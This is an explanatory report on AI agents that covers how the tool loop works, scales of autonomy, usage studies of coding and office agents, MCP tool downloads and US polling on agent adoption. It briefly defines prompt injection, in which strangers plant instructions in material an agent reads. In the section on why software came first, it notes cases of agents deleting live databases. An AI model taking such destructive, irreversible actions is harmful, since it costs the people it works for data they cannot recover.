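# AI agents in use and what the public knows about them

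## What is an AI agent, and how does it differ from a chatbot?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools over several steps to reach a goal, choosing at least some of the steps itself. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text (and often images) and produces text. A chatbot shows that text to a person and leaves any action to them. An agent uses the same kind of model, often the same one, but other software treats part of the model's output as instructions and carries them out, such as running a program, filling in a web form or sending a message. Many products now do both, sometimes within one conversation, so a product's name doesn't reliably show whether someone is using a chatbot or an agent.

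### How the loop works

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, boiled the idea down to one line: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." LLM stands for large language model, and Simon Willison is a programmer who had earlier gathered 211 definitions of "agent" by asking people on Twitter. Spelled out, the loop runs like this:

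1. Someone states a goal. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, passes the goal to the model together with a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a tool call, a request to do one thing outside the conversation, such as open a page or run a command.
3. The scaffold checks the request against whatever limits apply, then carries it out, refuses it, or asks the user first.
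4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation, where the model can read it.
5. The model writes another tool call, and the loop goes round again, or it writes a final answer or a question for the user, and the loop ends. A person can also interrupt, and a preset limit on time or money can cut the run short.

The model itself never touches a website or a file. It writes requests, and the scaffold acts on them or doesn't.

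Ordinary automation also clicks through pages and submits forms, but a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an explainer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, and submits the expense. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script would fail or submit the same claim again. The agent can detect that it is missing the cap and perhaps other rules, ask permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and revise its plan to fit the policy.

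### Changing a flight, with a chatbot and with an agent

Suppose a traveller has to move a Thursday flight to Friday. She pastes her confirmation email into a chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot tells her what the fare conditions allow and where airlines usually put the change button, and it may draft a note to the hotel. It may be wrong about the fee. But she still has to sign in, pick the flight and pay, so a mistake in the answer has no effect until she acts on it.

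She asks an agent to move the flight to Friday morning and let the hotel know. The agent might do this in seven steps, each made up of one or more tool calls.

| Step | Does it change anything outside? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in to the airline's site | Hardly (the site logs a visit) | Nothing to undo |
| Read the booking and the fare rules | No | Nothing to undo |
| Search for Friday flights | No | Nothing to undo |
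| Select a flight and fill in the change form | Not yet, though the airline may hold the seat briefly | Yes, by leaving the page |
| Confirm the change and pay the fee | Yes | Often not: the old seat may sell, and the airline may keep the fee |
| Move the calendar entry | Yes | Yes |
| Email the hotel | Yes | No, only send a correction |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models as agents, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, although the email looks like the most harmless step on the list. The scaffold handles a click that spends money the same way as a click that opens a page, so somebody has to decide beforehand which steps need a person's consent. OpenAI did so with Operator, the browser-based system it presented in January 2025 as its first agent. According to Willison, in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*,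 Operator often asked for confirmation, and in the demonstration OpenAI's staff took back control to type in the credit card details themselves.

Tools are the functions that the scaffold makes available to the model, such as web search, a calendar or a payment form. Without them, as Anthropic points out, the model could read a receipt but not file it. An agent's short-term memory is the running conversation, including every earlier tool call and result. For longer-term memory, Willison suggests giving the agent extra tools that save and look up information. Permissions determine which tool calls the agent can make without asking. For example, a user can let Claude read her calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Whatever the agent reads enters the same conversation as the user's request, so strangers can plant their own instructions in that material, which is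 called prompt injection.

A lead agent can assign parts of a task to subagents, which are additional instances of a model, each with its own conversation. In June 2025, Anthropic's research tool started three to five subagents at once. Subagents are expensive because they use many tokens, the fragments of text that models process. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, a single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a system of several agents used about fifteen times as many. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. It lets the maker of a calendar write one connector for many agents. Anthropic created MCP and has since donated it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software.

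### Five levels of autonomy

The booking agent could stop for consent at every click, only before paying, or never. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides this range into five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. The paper compares the levels using the same model, tools and request. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

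| Level and user's role | What happens to the request | Systems at this level, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on demand and completes lines of code. | Microsoft Copilot (office assistant), ChatGPT Canvas (shared editor) |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent edit a plan together and split the work. The user can take over any part at any time. | OpenAI Operator |
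| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further. The user comments but cannot take the controls. | Gemini Deep Research (research reports), Replit Agent and GitHub Copilot Agent (both coding) |
| L4, approver | The agent works alone and comes back only for a password, an access key or a yes to the format of the report. | Manus (general tasks), Devin and SWE-agent (both coding) |
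| L5, observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log or hit an emergency off-switch. | Voyager (game playing), The AI Scientist (automated research) |

L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart. Both agents check with the user about the format of the report, but an L3 agent asks what she wants, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks her to confirm it. The booking agent is at L4 if it does everything alone and stops only before paying.

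Autonomy in this sense differs from ability. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only operate a calculator but is highly autonomous because it runs all day in the background without supervision. A far more capable agent that checks with its user before each action has low autonomy. They also say that a higher level does not necessarily mean a better agent. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as closed test environments or material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

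A product rarely stays at one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025 and rates each on this scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers L1 to L4. It behaves much like a chatbot in planning mode, but takes many steps without asking when auto-approve is on. ChatGPT Agent covers L2 to L4. Breeze, which customers of the software firm HubSpot use to build their own agents, operates at L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and at L5 when a database change triggers that agent with nobody watching.

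These spans cast some doubt on the idea that autonomy is a developer's design decision. Anthropic instead treats it as something that emerges in use from the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user chooses to supervise. That description seems better for products with an auto-approve switch, since the developer sets the range of autonomy and the user decides where in it to work. A level therefore describes a way of using a product, and saying that a product "is L4" usually means that it can go as high as L4.

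Other scales are in use, and their level numbers don't match. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), by the software engineer Addy Osmani, presents a scale for coding agents that runs from 0 to 5. Its Level 4 means several agents working in parallel, which has no counterpart in Feng and colleagues' L4. Osmani thinks an engineer normally moves between several levels in a single day, and that the highest level used for a task should depend on its risk and how easily it can be undone.

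### What counts as an agent

The dispute over what "agent" means is older than language models. In 1994 the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge repeated a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" was embarrassing for their field, just as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of AI. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) found that there was still no standard definition. The lack of one matters because companies, pollsters and researchers all count agents, and their counts depend on which systems they include.

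Staufer and colleagues have the strictest test of the three that matter most here. A system must meet four criteria:

- *Autonomy:* it works at L2 or above.
- *Goal complexity:* it can take a high-level instruction and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- *Environmental interaction:* it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things there as well as look at them.
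- *Generality:* it can cope with vague instructions and new tasks.

A chatbot that only converses fails the third criterion. The first criterion is less precise than it looks, because Staufer and colleagues define L2 as a system that performs most tasks independently, while Feng and colleagues describe L3 in nearly the same way. A borderline product could therefore meet or fail the criterion, depending on which scale is used.

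To be included in the Index, an agent must also meet conditions that aren't part of the definition. It must be open to the public, work without programming skill and serve general purposes. It also needs some mark of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth a billion dollars. ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet (a web browser with an agent in it) and Microsoft Copilot Studio (a kit businesses use to make agents) are all included. GitHub Copilot is excluded because it only does coding. Claude Code is also marketed for coding, but it is included because it can do general work by writing code. The Index also excludes tools for legal analysis, systems that companies keep for internal use and toolkits for programmers. A product left out of the Index can still be an agent. For example, Feng and colleagues put GitHub's Copilot agent at L3.

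Anthropic's usage study uses a much broader definition. It counts as an agent any system "equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code or messaging other agents. The system doesn't have to take a minimum number of steps, have a certain level of autonomy or handle a wide range of tasks. The definition includes coding-only products and private systems that Anthropic's customers have built, but not chatbots without tools. Anthropic uses this loose definition because it often cannot tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same run of an agent, so it counts individual tool calls instead. As a result, even a system that makes a single tool call on explicit orders counts as an agent. The data cover only systems that use Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's explainer on trustworthy agents uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to direct its own processes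 and tool use.

Companies use the term even more loosely. Microsoft's *Introduction to agents* describes agents as "specialized AI assistants with custom knowledge, skills, and tools". It recommends the simpler of its two types for jobs such as summarising information or extracting data, which a chatbot with access to the right documents could do. OpenAI describes an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", but doesn't specify what counts as work. Willison often encounters business people who use "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a similar standard in October 2025, when he likened agents to an employee or an intern, and he thought no existing product met it.

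Vendors have an obvious commercial reason to use the term loosely. Gartner (2025), a consultancy, uses "agent washing" to describe vendors relabelling old chatbots and office automation as agents. It estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors of agents were "real". Gartner does not explain its method in the announcement, and the figure counts companies, not products, so it suggests that relabelling was common but is weaker evidence of how common.

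A company with forty Microsoft assistants that answer questions from its staff handbook could truthfully report in a survey that it has forty agents. The Index would list all forty under a single entry, Copilot Studio. Anthropic's data would include them only if they called tools through an Anthropic model. Even a count of running agents may mean little. In a May 2026 remark included in Willison's collection, Boris Mann compared the phrase "11 AI agents" to having 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs open.

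### From prototypes to products

The first agents built on language models were research projects. In 2022, WebShop had them buy goods on a simulated shopping site. A year later, Voyager had a model explore the game Minecraft by writing code to act in it. In 2024, developers turned to work that people are paid to do. SWE-agent tried to fix reported bugs in real software projects, and the start-up Cognition announced Devin as "the first AI software engineer".

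Agents that could operate a computer screen came next. In October 2024, Anthropic released a demonstration of a model using a computer, which users had to run on their own machines. Willison kept a screenshot of it filling in a sudoku with numbers that break the rules. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month, and ran the browser on its own computers. Claude Code appeared in February and went on general release in May. Within eight days in May, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral all added MCP to the interfaces programmers use to access their models. ChatGPT Agent came out in July. Of the 30 products in the Index, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025, and 20 supported MCP by the end of 2025.

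In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent, drew wide attention and considerable alarm. Anthropic's Claude Cowork applied Claude Code's approach to office tasks such as managing files and submitting expenses. Programmers, who had adopted agents first, were by then starting to run many at once. In July 2026 Osmani described the most advanced setup as a manager agent that starts when a new bug report arrives, assigns the work to other agents, checks the results, and refers to a person only the decisions a person must make.

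## What are agents being used for?

Agents do more software work than any other kind, according to most of the usage records that companies and researchers have published. That work includes writing code, testing it, installing it and keeping it running. But most of the records come from tools made for programmers, so they probably overstate software's lead.

Most of the evidence comes from four studies. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of Codex, which OpenAI released in April 2025 as a coding agent and later extended to office work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Claude Code. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogues the tools that developers publish for agents through MCP, whichever company's model the agent runs on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026)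 reports what people who build agents said their systems do.

| Evidence | What the researchers examined | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex records | Use of Codex and ChatGPT by individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff | August 2025 to June 2026 | Other companies' agents, and whether the work was any good |
| Claude Code sessions | About 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people | October 2025 to April 2026 | Runs with no person taking part, and what became of the work |
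| MCP tools | 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers | November 2024 to February 2026 | Private tools, and whether anyone used a tool after downloading it |
| Builders of agents | A survey of 306 people, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial, and 20 interviews | April to November 2025 | Abandoned projects, and builders whom the researchers' networks didn't reach |

OpenAI and Anthropic studied their own products, and each has a commercial interest in showing that people use them widely. To protect privacy, both companies had a language model read and label the conversations, so their categories are estimates. OpenAI checked how it sorted users on a small sample of its own employees, and the labels matched the job titles of over 90% of both the engineers and the sales staff. Anthropic compared its labels with automatic logs, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions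 labelled as creating or modifying code.

### What people hand to a coding agent

Anthropic classified each Claude Code session by the one activity that best described it. Over the seven months, 56% of sessions were for working on code: 26% for fixing it, 25% for building something new, and 5% for testing it or directing other agents. Another 17% were for installing, configuring or monitoring software. In 14%, people explored an existing system or planned a change, and in 13% they wanted a data analysis or a written document.

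Over those months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together doubled from about 10% of sessions to about 20% by April 2026, even though the product is made for programmers.

In sessions with Claude, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude.

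Codex users also delegate mostly software work. Johnston and colleagues found that individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own staff all used it most for engineering operations, writing code, understanding code, managing applications and checking that changes work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, an analysis of more than ten million messages from its business customers, found that coding and the operation of systems or agents made up nearly 75% of messages to its agents. The same customers used ChatGPT mainly for writing.

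People have also been giving agents bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, and in May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated the hours, using a 0.1% sample of individuals who let OpenAI train on their data. Codex may not have finished all of these requests. Anthropic compared sessions with freelance job postings and estimated that the average session's value rose 27% between October and April, though it considers the prices too coarse to read as dollar amounts.

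### How far use has spread beyond programmers

Weekly users of Codex increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, but it was still a minority product. Johnston and colleagues measured what share of people who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex, and what share of the two products' combined output came from it.

| Type of account, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
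|---|---|---|
| Individual plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations' plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

The columns differ so much because people who adopt an agent generate far more text with it than other people do with a chatbot. The same gap appears within professions. Codex produced 26.8% of the output of the average engineer at a customer organisation, but 88.3% of the combined output of all those engineers. For legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. Shares of combined output therefore mostly reflect heavy users.

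Growth figures need similar care, because a small starting number can produce a large multiple. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of Codex users who weren't developers grew 137-fold on individual plans and 189-fold on organisations' plans. *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly users in legal departments grew 108-fold from February, compared with fivefold among engineers, but Codex had almost no lawyers to begin with. Of the work the average person in a legal department did with OpenAI's products, 98% was still in ChatGPT.

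Developers were still the majority of Codex users in June. Johnston and colleagues' detailed labels add up to roughly 59% of users on individual plans and 68% on organisations' plans. General knowledge workers, including marketers, students and project managers, made up about 30% and 26% respectively. Personal uses such as hobbies and household finances accounted for about 8% and 4%. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gave a lower figure for knowledge workers, about 20% of more than five million weekly users. The two sources may have defined the category differently.

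People who aren't programmers may still use agents to program. Over a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff produced with Codex was engineering or coding. In design departments at customer companies, coding made up almost 60% of messages to agents, and recruiters devoted 32% of theirs to operating systems or agents. Software work is therefore spreading to other professions while agents also take on other kinds of work, and counting non-developers doesn't show how much of each is happening.

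People don't always use Codex as an agent. Someone who asks it to explain a file and reads the answer, for example, is using it as a chatbot. In the week before 11 June, only 60.3% of Codex turns used an outside tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

What agents are used for varies a good deal by product. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (July 2026) found that roughly half of the use of its office agent was "the work around the work", meaning tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main responsibility. Coding made up a small share. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* lists sales operations at 4%, personal assistance at 3.8% and education at 2.4%. Developers still build software in Claude Code but use Cowork for the communication that surrounds it, so looking only at Claude Code would miss that part of their work.

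Use of Perplexity's Comet browser shows the same pattern. In a comparison Stein assembled from earlier studies, computing and mathematical work made up 30.4% of queries to Comet's agent in mid-2025, compared with 58% of the text processed by OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. In Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls, software made up nearly half. The comparison is rough because the units differ, but a browser for the general public clearly attracts a wider range of tasks than a service for developers.

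All of these proportions may have changed since. On 30 September 2026, IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report, reported OpenAI's new figure of over 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work together. ChatGPT Work is OpenAI's agent for people who aren't developers, so the total isn't comparable with June's figure for Codex alone.

### Do people without coding experience succeed?

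Anthropic's Claude Code study is fairly encouraging, though it did not directly measure coding experience. It inferred people's occupations in about 70% of sessions, using clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents they mentioned. A lawyer who built a script to find missing contract clauses counted as a lawyer.

The study's strictest measure, verified success, requires a model reading the transcript to judge that the person achieved the goal, plus at least one hard sign of it, such as a passing test or a saved change to the project. Among sessions that changed at least one line of code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Plenty of successful work leaves no hard sign in a transcript, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that most sessions failed.

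Users' understanding of the task made more difference than their occupation. Anthropic rated this understanding in each session on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules the script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language rates as a beginner.

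| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates compare sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad kind of user. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working grasp of the problem is enough to get most of the benefit. Experts also got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each instruction, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices.

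The lawyers and accountants in these data chose to use a coding agent, and some may have been programming for years. The expertise result is also circular, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and then judged success from the same transcript. A session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the finished code. The study is decent evidence that people outside software jobs can direct a coding agent if they know their own subject. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if every office worker had to use one.

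### From tools that read to tools that act

An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected public servers from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and from a registry called Smithery. A language model then sorted their tools by what they let an agent do:

- *Perception* tools read something, such as the tickets on sale at Ticketmaster.
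- *Reasoning* tools help with analysis or planning. Calculators and memory aids belong here.
- *Action* tools change something outside, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring cryptocurrency.

Fourteen human experts checked samples of these labels and agreed with 81% of them.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the increase came from general tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose more steeply, from 21% to 71%. Only 36% of the tools that developers had published could act, a much smaller share than in downloads, and half could only read information.

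Downloads are a weak measure of use. Stein had figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. One download of a browser server with a dozen action tools therefore adds a dozen uses, even if the agent never clicks on anything. Automatic systems may download the same server again each time they start a new machine, while a connector that a company hosts online may never appear in the count. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The change is large enough that its direction is probably right, but 65% of downloads does not mean 65% of what agents do.

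Software and IT tools made up 67% of the collection, and servers devoted mainly to them received 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but about 5% of server downloads. Scientific and technical work accounted for 5% of the tools and 3% of server downloads. The download figures come from two registries that programmers use, which inflates software's share. On Smithery, which also counts some servers that run online, software's share of use was about 80%.

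The United States accounted for about half of downloads of servers with action tools, Western Europe for about a fifth, and China and Singapore for about 5% each. Stein gives the American share as 57% in the conclusion, without explaining the difference. The country data cover only 528 servers, end in October 2025 and come from a registry with mainly Western users, so they are weak evidence of the level of agent use in China.

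### Agents inside organisations

Usage records show how much agents are used, but not how many different jobs organisations have found for them. Pan and colleagues looked at deployed agents and found a much more even spread across fields. Of the 69 agents whose makers named a field, 48% were used in technology, 44% in finance and banking, and 42% in corporate services, and an agent could belong to several fields. The agents covered 26 fields in all, including healthcare, retail, construction and the paint industry.

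This survey counts a bank's compliance assistant and a coding agent used by ten thousand engineers once each, whereas the engineers would dominate any count of messages. That is how finance can be almost level with technology in the survey but far behind it in the download data. Software's lead is also probably larger in the amount of work agents do than in the number of uses people have found for them.

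About 93% of the 67 deployed agents with data on users mainly served people, not other software. The main users were employees of the same organisation for 52% of the agents and outside customers for 40%. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that they deliberately started with employees, because mistakes do less harm there and someone is available to catch them. The most common reasons for building an agent were to raise productivity (80%) and to reduce hours of human work (72%).

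Many of these agents have limited autonomy. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the main sequence of tasks in advance. One of these agents helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out the stages but can't change their order. Another model scores its confidence in each result, and experts review the doubtful results and a random sample of the rest.

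Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and at events for people who build agents, and set out to study deployments that worked. Their percentages therefore describe a willing and fairly successful group in 2025. They can't show what proportion of all agent projects reach production, or how many of the world's agents are used in banks.

### Four deployments

*Software engineering at OpenAI.* OpenAI's engineers use Codex to write and debug code, check changes and configure systems. They assign the work, follow several agents at once and review the results. According to OpenAI, by June 2026 its average engineer generated 99% of their output with Codex instead of ChatGPT, and median output in engineering was 27 times its level in November 2025. Output here means text generated, so these figures don't show whether the engineers shipped more features or introduced fewer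 faults. OpenAI is also an extreme case, because its staff can use as much AI as they like and work alongside the people who make it.

*Customer service voice agents.* Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, both unnamed, run agents that hold spoken conversations. A language model decides what to say, and speech software says it. On one of the systems, people adapt the dialogue and available tools to each client company and use the client's feedback to correct the agent. Speed is the hardest part, because a caller won't wait a minute for an answer. The study gives no figures for problems solved or callers satisfied, so it doesn't show whether the agents serve customers well.

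*Purchases: Perplexity's Comet.* Comet's agent can carry out errands such as booking a flight. A study of its early use, summarised by Johnston and colleagues, found that shopping and travel were among the main kinds of task. The study counted requests by topic, so it doesn't show whether the agent paid or the user took over at the checkout, as OpenAI's staff did when they demonstrated Operator. It also didn't measure completed orders, wrong orders or money saved. Stein's data suggests that agents may come to make more payments, since the number of public MCP servers able to make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But this reflects how many developers have built a way for agents to pay, not how many purchases followed.

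*Research: Fermat's Last Theorem.* Anthropic had Claude write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task was to turn a very long human argument into a form with no gaps. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days. People chose the goal, and in any work of this kind someone must confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it. The result was the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, a far clearer outcome than in any of the other three deployments.

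### Why software came first

The usual explanation is that software suits agents. OpenAI points out that a codebase gives an agent clear context and that tests make its output easier to verify. Pan and colleagues call coding a rare case in which verification is quick, because an agent can run the program and use any error message to try again. Code is also already digital, so the agent doesn't have to handle physical objects. Because programmers keep every earlier version of their code, they can usually undo a bad change in seconds.

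If these conditions matter, they should also help to predict how agents fare elsewhere. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Kind of work | Already digital? | Quick to check? | Easy to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Yes | Yes, with tests | Yes |
| Operating live systems | Yes | Partly | Not always |
| Computer-checked proofs | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes |
| Legal and insurance paperwork | Mostly | No | Only before someone acts on it |
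| Spoken customer service | Yes | No | No |
| Purchases and payments | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |

Computer-checked proofs meet all three conditions, and an agent could work on one for 11 days with little help. Insurance approvals are harder because feedback arrives late, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. A company uses an agent for them anyway, with people checking its work in place of the missing tests. In the survey, 74% of the systems with data on evaluation also relied on human reviewers. Agents can be used in fields without quick checks, but they are more expensive to use there because someone has to read the output.

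Legal work at OpenAI poses a bigger problem for the checkability explanation. In January 2026 the company's legal and recruiting staff barely used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. Contracts did not become easier to check in that time, but the tools had improved, and the company was training staff and encouraging every department to use them. Checkability may explain why engineers started earlier, but it can't explain why everyone else caught up so fast. The figures measure how much the lawyers used the agent, not how far they trusted it, so they may still have checked every line themselves.

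Finance doesn't fit well with the idea that agents are used where mistakes can be undone. Stein found that most action tools serve occupations with moderate stakes, such as systems administration, but that high-stakes financial occupations have more of these tools than this pattern would suggest. Some of them send cryptocurrency, which is very hard to get back. But publishing a tool is easy, so this may reflect developers' enthusiasm more than customers' willingness to let agents move their money.

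Software doesn't always meet the third condition either. Restoring an earlier version of the code doesn't bring back a deleted customer database, and Stein cites cases in which agents deleted live databases. Operating software was one of the fastest-growing uses of Claude Code, so some of the growth within software is in work where mistakes are harder to reverse.

Software leads other uses of agents partly for reasons that have little to do with the nature of the work. AI companies started there because better coding agents speed up their own research. The agents' developers were also programmers, who understood the task and could test the agents on their own work. The first version of Codex ran only in a command line, which most office workers never open. Claude Cowork has an easier interface to use, and its users have mostly used it for routine office tasks.

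## How many people and firms use agents, and how is this measured?

By March 2026, around 4% or 5% of American adults had used something they recognised as an AI agent, according to the best survey question so far. The share has probably grown since. No survey of similar quality gives a figure for firms. The much larger "AI adoption" figures are easily mistaken for figures about agents, but they are counts of chatbot users, or of everyone who works for a company where somebody uses AI. Nearly all of the good surveys cover only the United States.

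### Asking people

The most direct evidence comes from a polling series by Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI, and the polling company Ipsos. One report in the series, Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), covers 2,021 American adults interviewed in early March. Ipsos recruits its probability-based panel by drawing postal addresses at random, so its answers can represent all American adults, including those with no interest in technology. Ipsos (2026) published the topline, which lists every question with its results.

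The interviewers first asked which AI services people had used in the past week. ChatGPT was the most common, used by 31% of adults, while 21% had used Google Gemini and 11% Microsoft Copilot. 49% had used none, and 1% skipped the question. The 1,032 people who had used at least one then saw a list of ways to interact with an AI service and ticked all those they had ever tried. Of this group, 75% had typed a question, the most common answer, 48% had asked the AI to search the web, and 15% had held a voice conversation. The least common answer, ticked by 9%, was "Used an AI system that autonomously completed tasks", with an autonomous AI agent given as the example.

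In April, NBC News' *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S.* reported that 8% of AI users had used an agent in the past week. The story also quoted Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a non-profit, who called this "One in 12 Americans". One in 12 is 8.3%, so he had applied a percentage of AI users to the whole country. The base, meaning the group of which the percentage is a share, was only about half of adults:

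9% of AI users × 50% of adults who used AI that week = 4.5% of all adults

Starting from the 8% in the news story gives 4%. The difference between 8% and 9% may arise because the research group removed a few invalid responses before its own analysis. The correct phrase would have been "one in 22 Americans", or one in 25 using the 4% figure. The US has about 270 million adults, so the mistake adds roughly 10 million people who had not reported using an agent.

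A later figure from the same series confirms the conversion. In the March topline, 16% of AI users had used AI on six or seven days of the week. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) gives the March share of all adults as 8%, which is what 16% of AI users amounts to if half of adults use AI.

The news story also changed the period. Ipsos asked whether people had *ever* used such a system, and the topline doesn't show how many did so that week. The 4.5% figure is therefore a maximum for weekly use, since anyone who used an agent that week should have been counted among the week's AI users and ticked the box. It is closer to a minimum for use at any time, because someone who tried an agent in January but used no AI in the first week of March never saw the question.

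The story's headline has a similar problem with its base. In the topline, 20% of employed people who had used AI that week said an AI service now did parts of their job. The share among all employed people is probably lower.

### How far to trust the 4.5%

Sampling error is modest, putting the share of adults who use agents between about 3.6% and 5.4%. Careless answers are a bigger concern with a figure this small. About 93 people ticked the agent box, and if two in every hundred AI users ticked it by mistake, the true share of AI users who use agents would be 7%.

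The wording also left each respondent to decide what "autonomously completed tasks" means. Somebody who got a finished cover letter from a chatbot might say yes, while somebody else may have used an agent without knowing it. A model that searches the web, reads the results and decides to search again is running tools in a loop, which is enough to make it an agent under Willison's definition. Among AI users, 48% had had an AI search the web for them, or about 24% of adults. Some of those searches were surely a single lookup, but the gap between 4.5% and 24% suggests how much the estimate depends on how agents are distinguished from chatbots with tools. The 2025 AI Agent Index would not count web search alone, since it requires an agent to be able to change things.

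"AI user" is a loose category too. Nearly half of the people who said they had used Gemini had seen an AI summary at the top of their Google results, and some of them may not have used Gemini in any other way. A stricter definition would count fewer people as AI users, which would raise the percentage of them who had tried an agent even though the number of agent users hadn't changed. Shares of all adults don't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them.

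### After March

The series has continued, but later waves are mainly about AI in general. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on a July survey in which Ipsos screened 1,747 adults and found 1,106 with jobs. Ipsos asked them about ten common work tasks, such as analysing data and keeping records. One in five workers said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

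Despite the word "delegates", the 20% is not a count of agent users. It would include a manager who used to send reports to an assistant for summarising and now pastes them into a chatbot. The report has no separate figure for agents, but it shows that AI rarely took over a whole task. Even among workers who design computer systems or software, the group with the highest rate, 57% used AI for that work but only 10% said it did all or almost all of it.

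By August, 19% of adults used AI at least six days a week, up from 8% in March, according to Edelman. This is the strongest sign in the series that use has deepened, and agents probably played some part in it. But the 19% includes people who only chat with ChatGPT every evening, so it doesn't show that agent use has also doubled.

Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the method of the monthly tracker that began with the October wave. That wave surveyed 2,015 adults on 9–11 October. Respondents first read that "AI service" means consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. This definition doesn't mention agents and might lead people to leave out one that their employer had built. The wording changed from "past week" to "past 7 days", and the scale for days of use now stops at "5 or more days", so the tracker cannot extend the comparison of people who use AI at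 least six days a week. The list of services includes one that doesn't exist, and the pollster removes anyone who claims to have used it, which is a very useful check when measuring a rare behaviour like using an agent.

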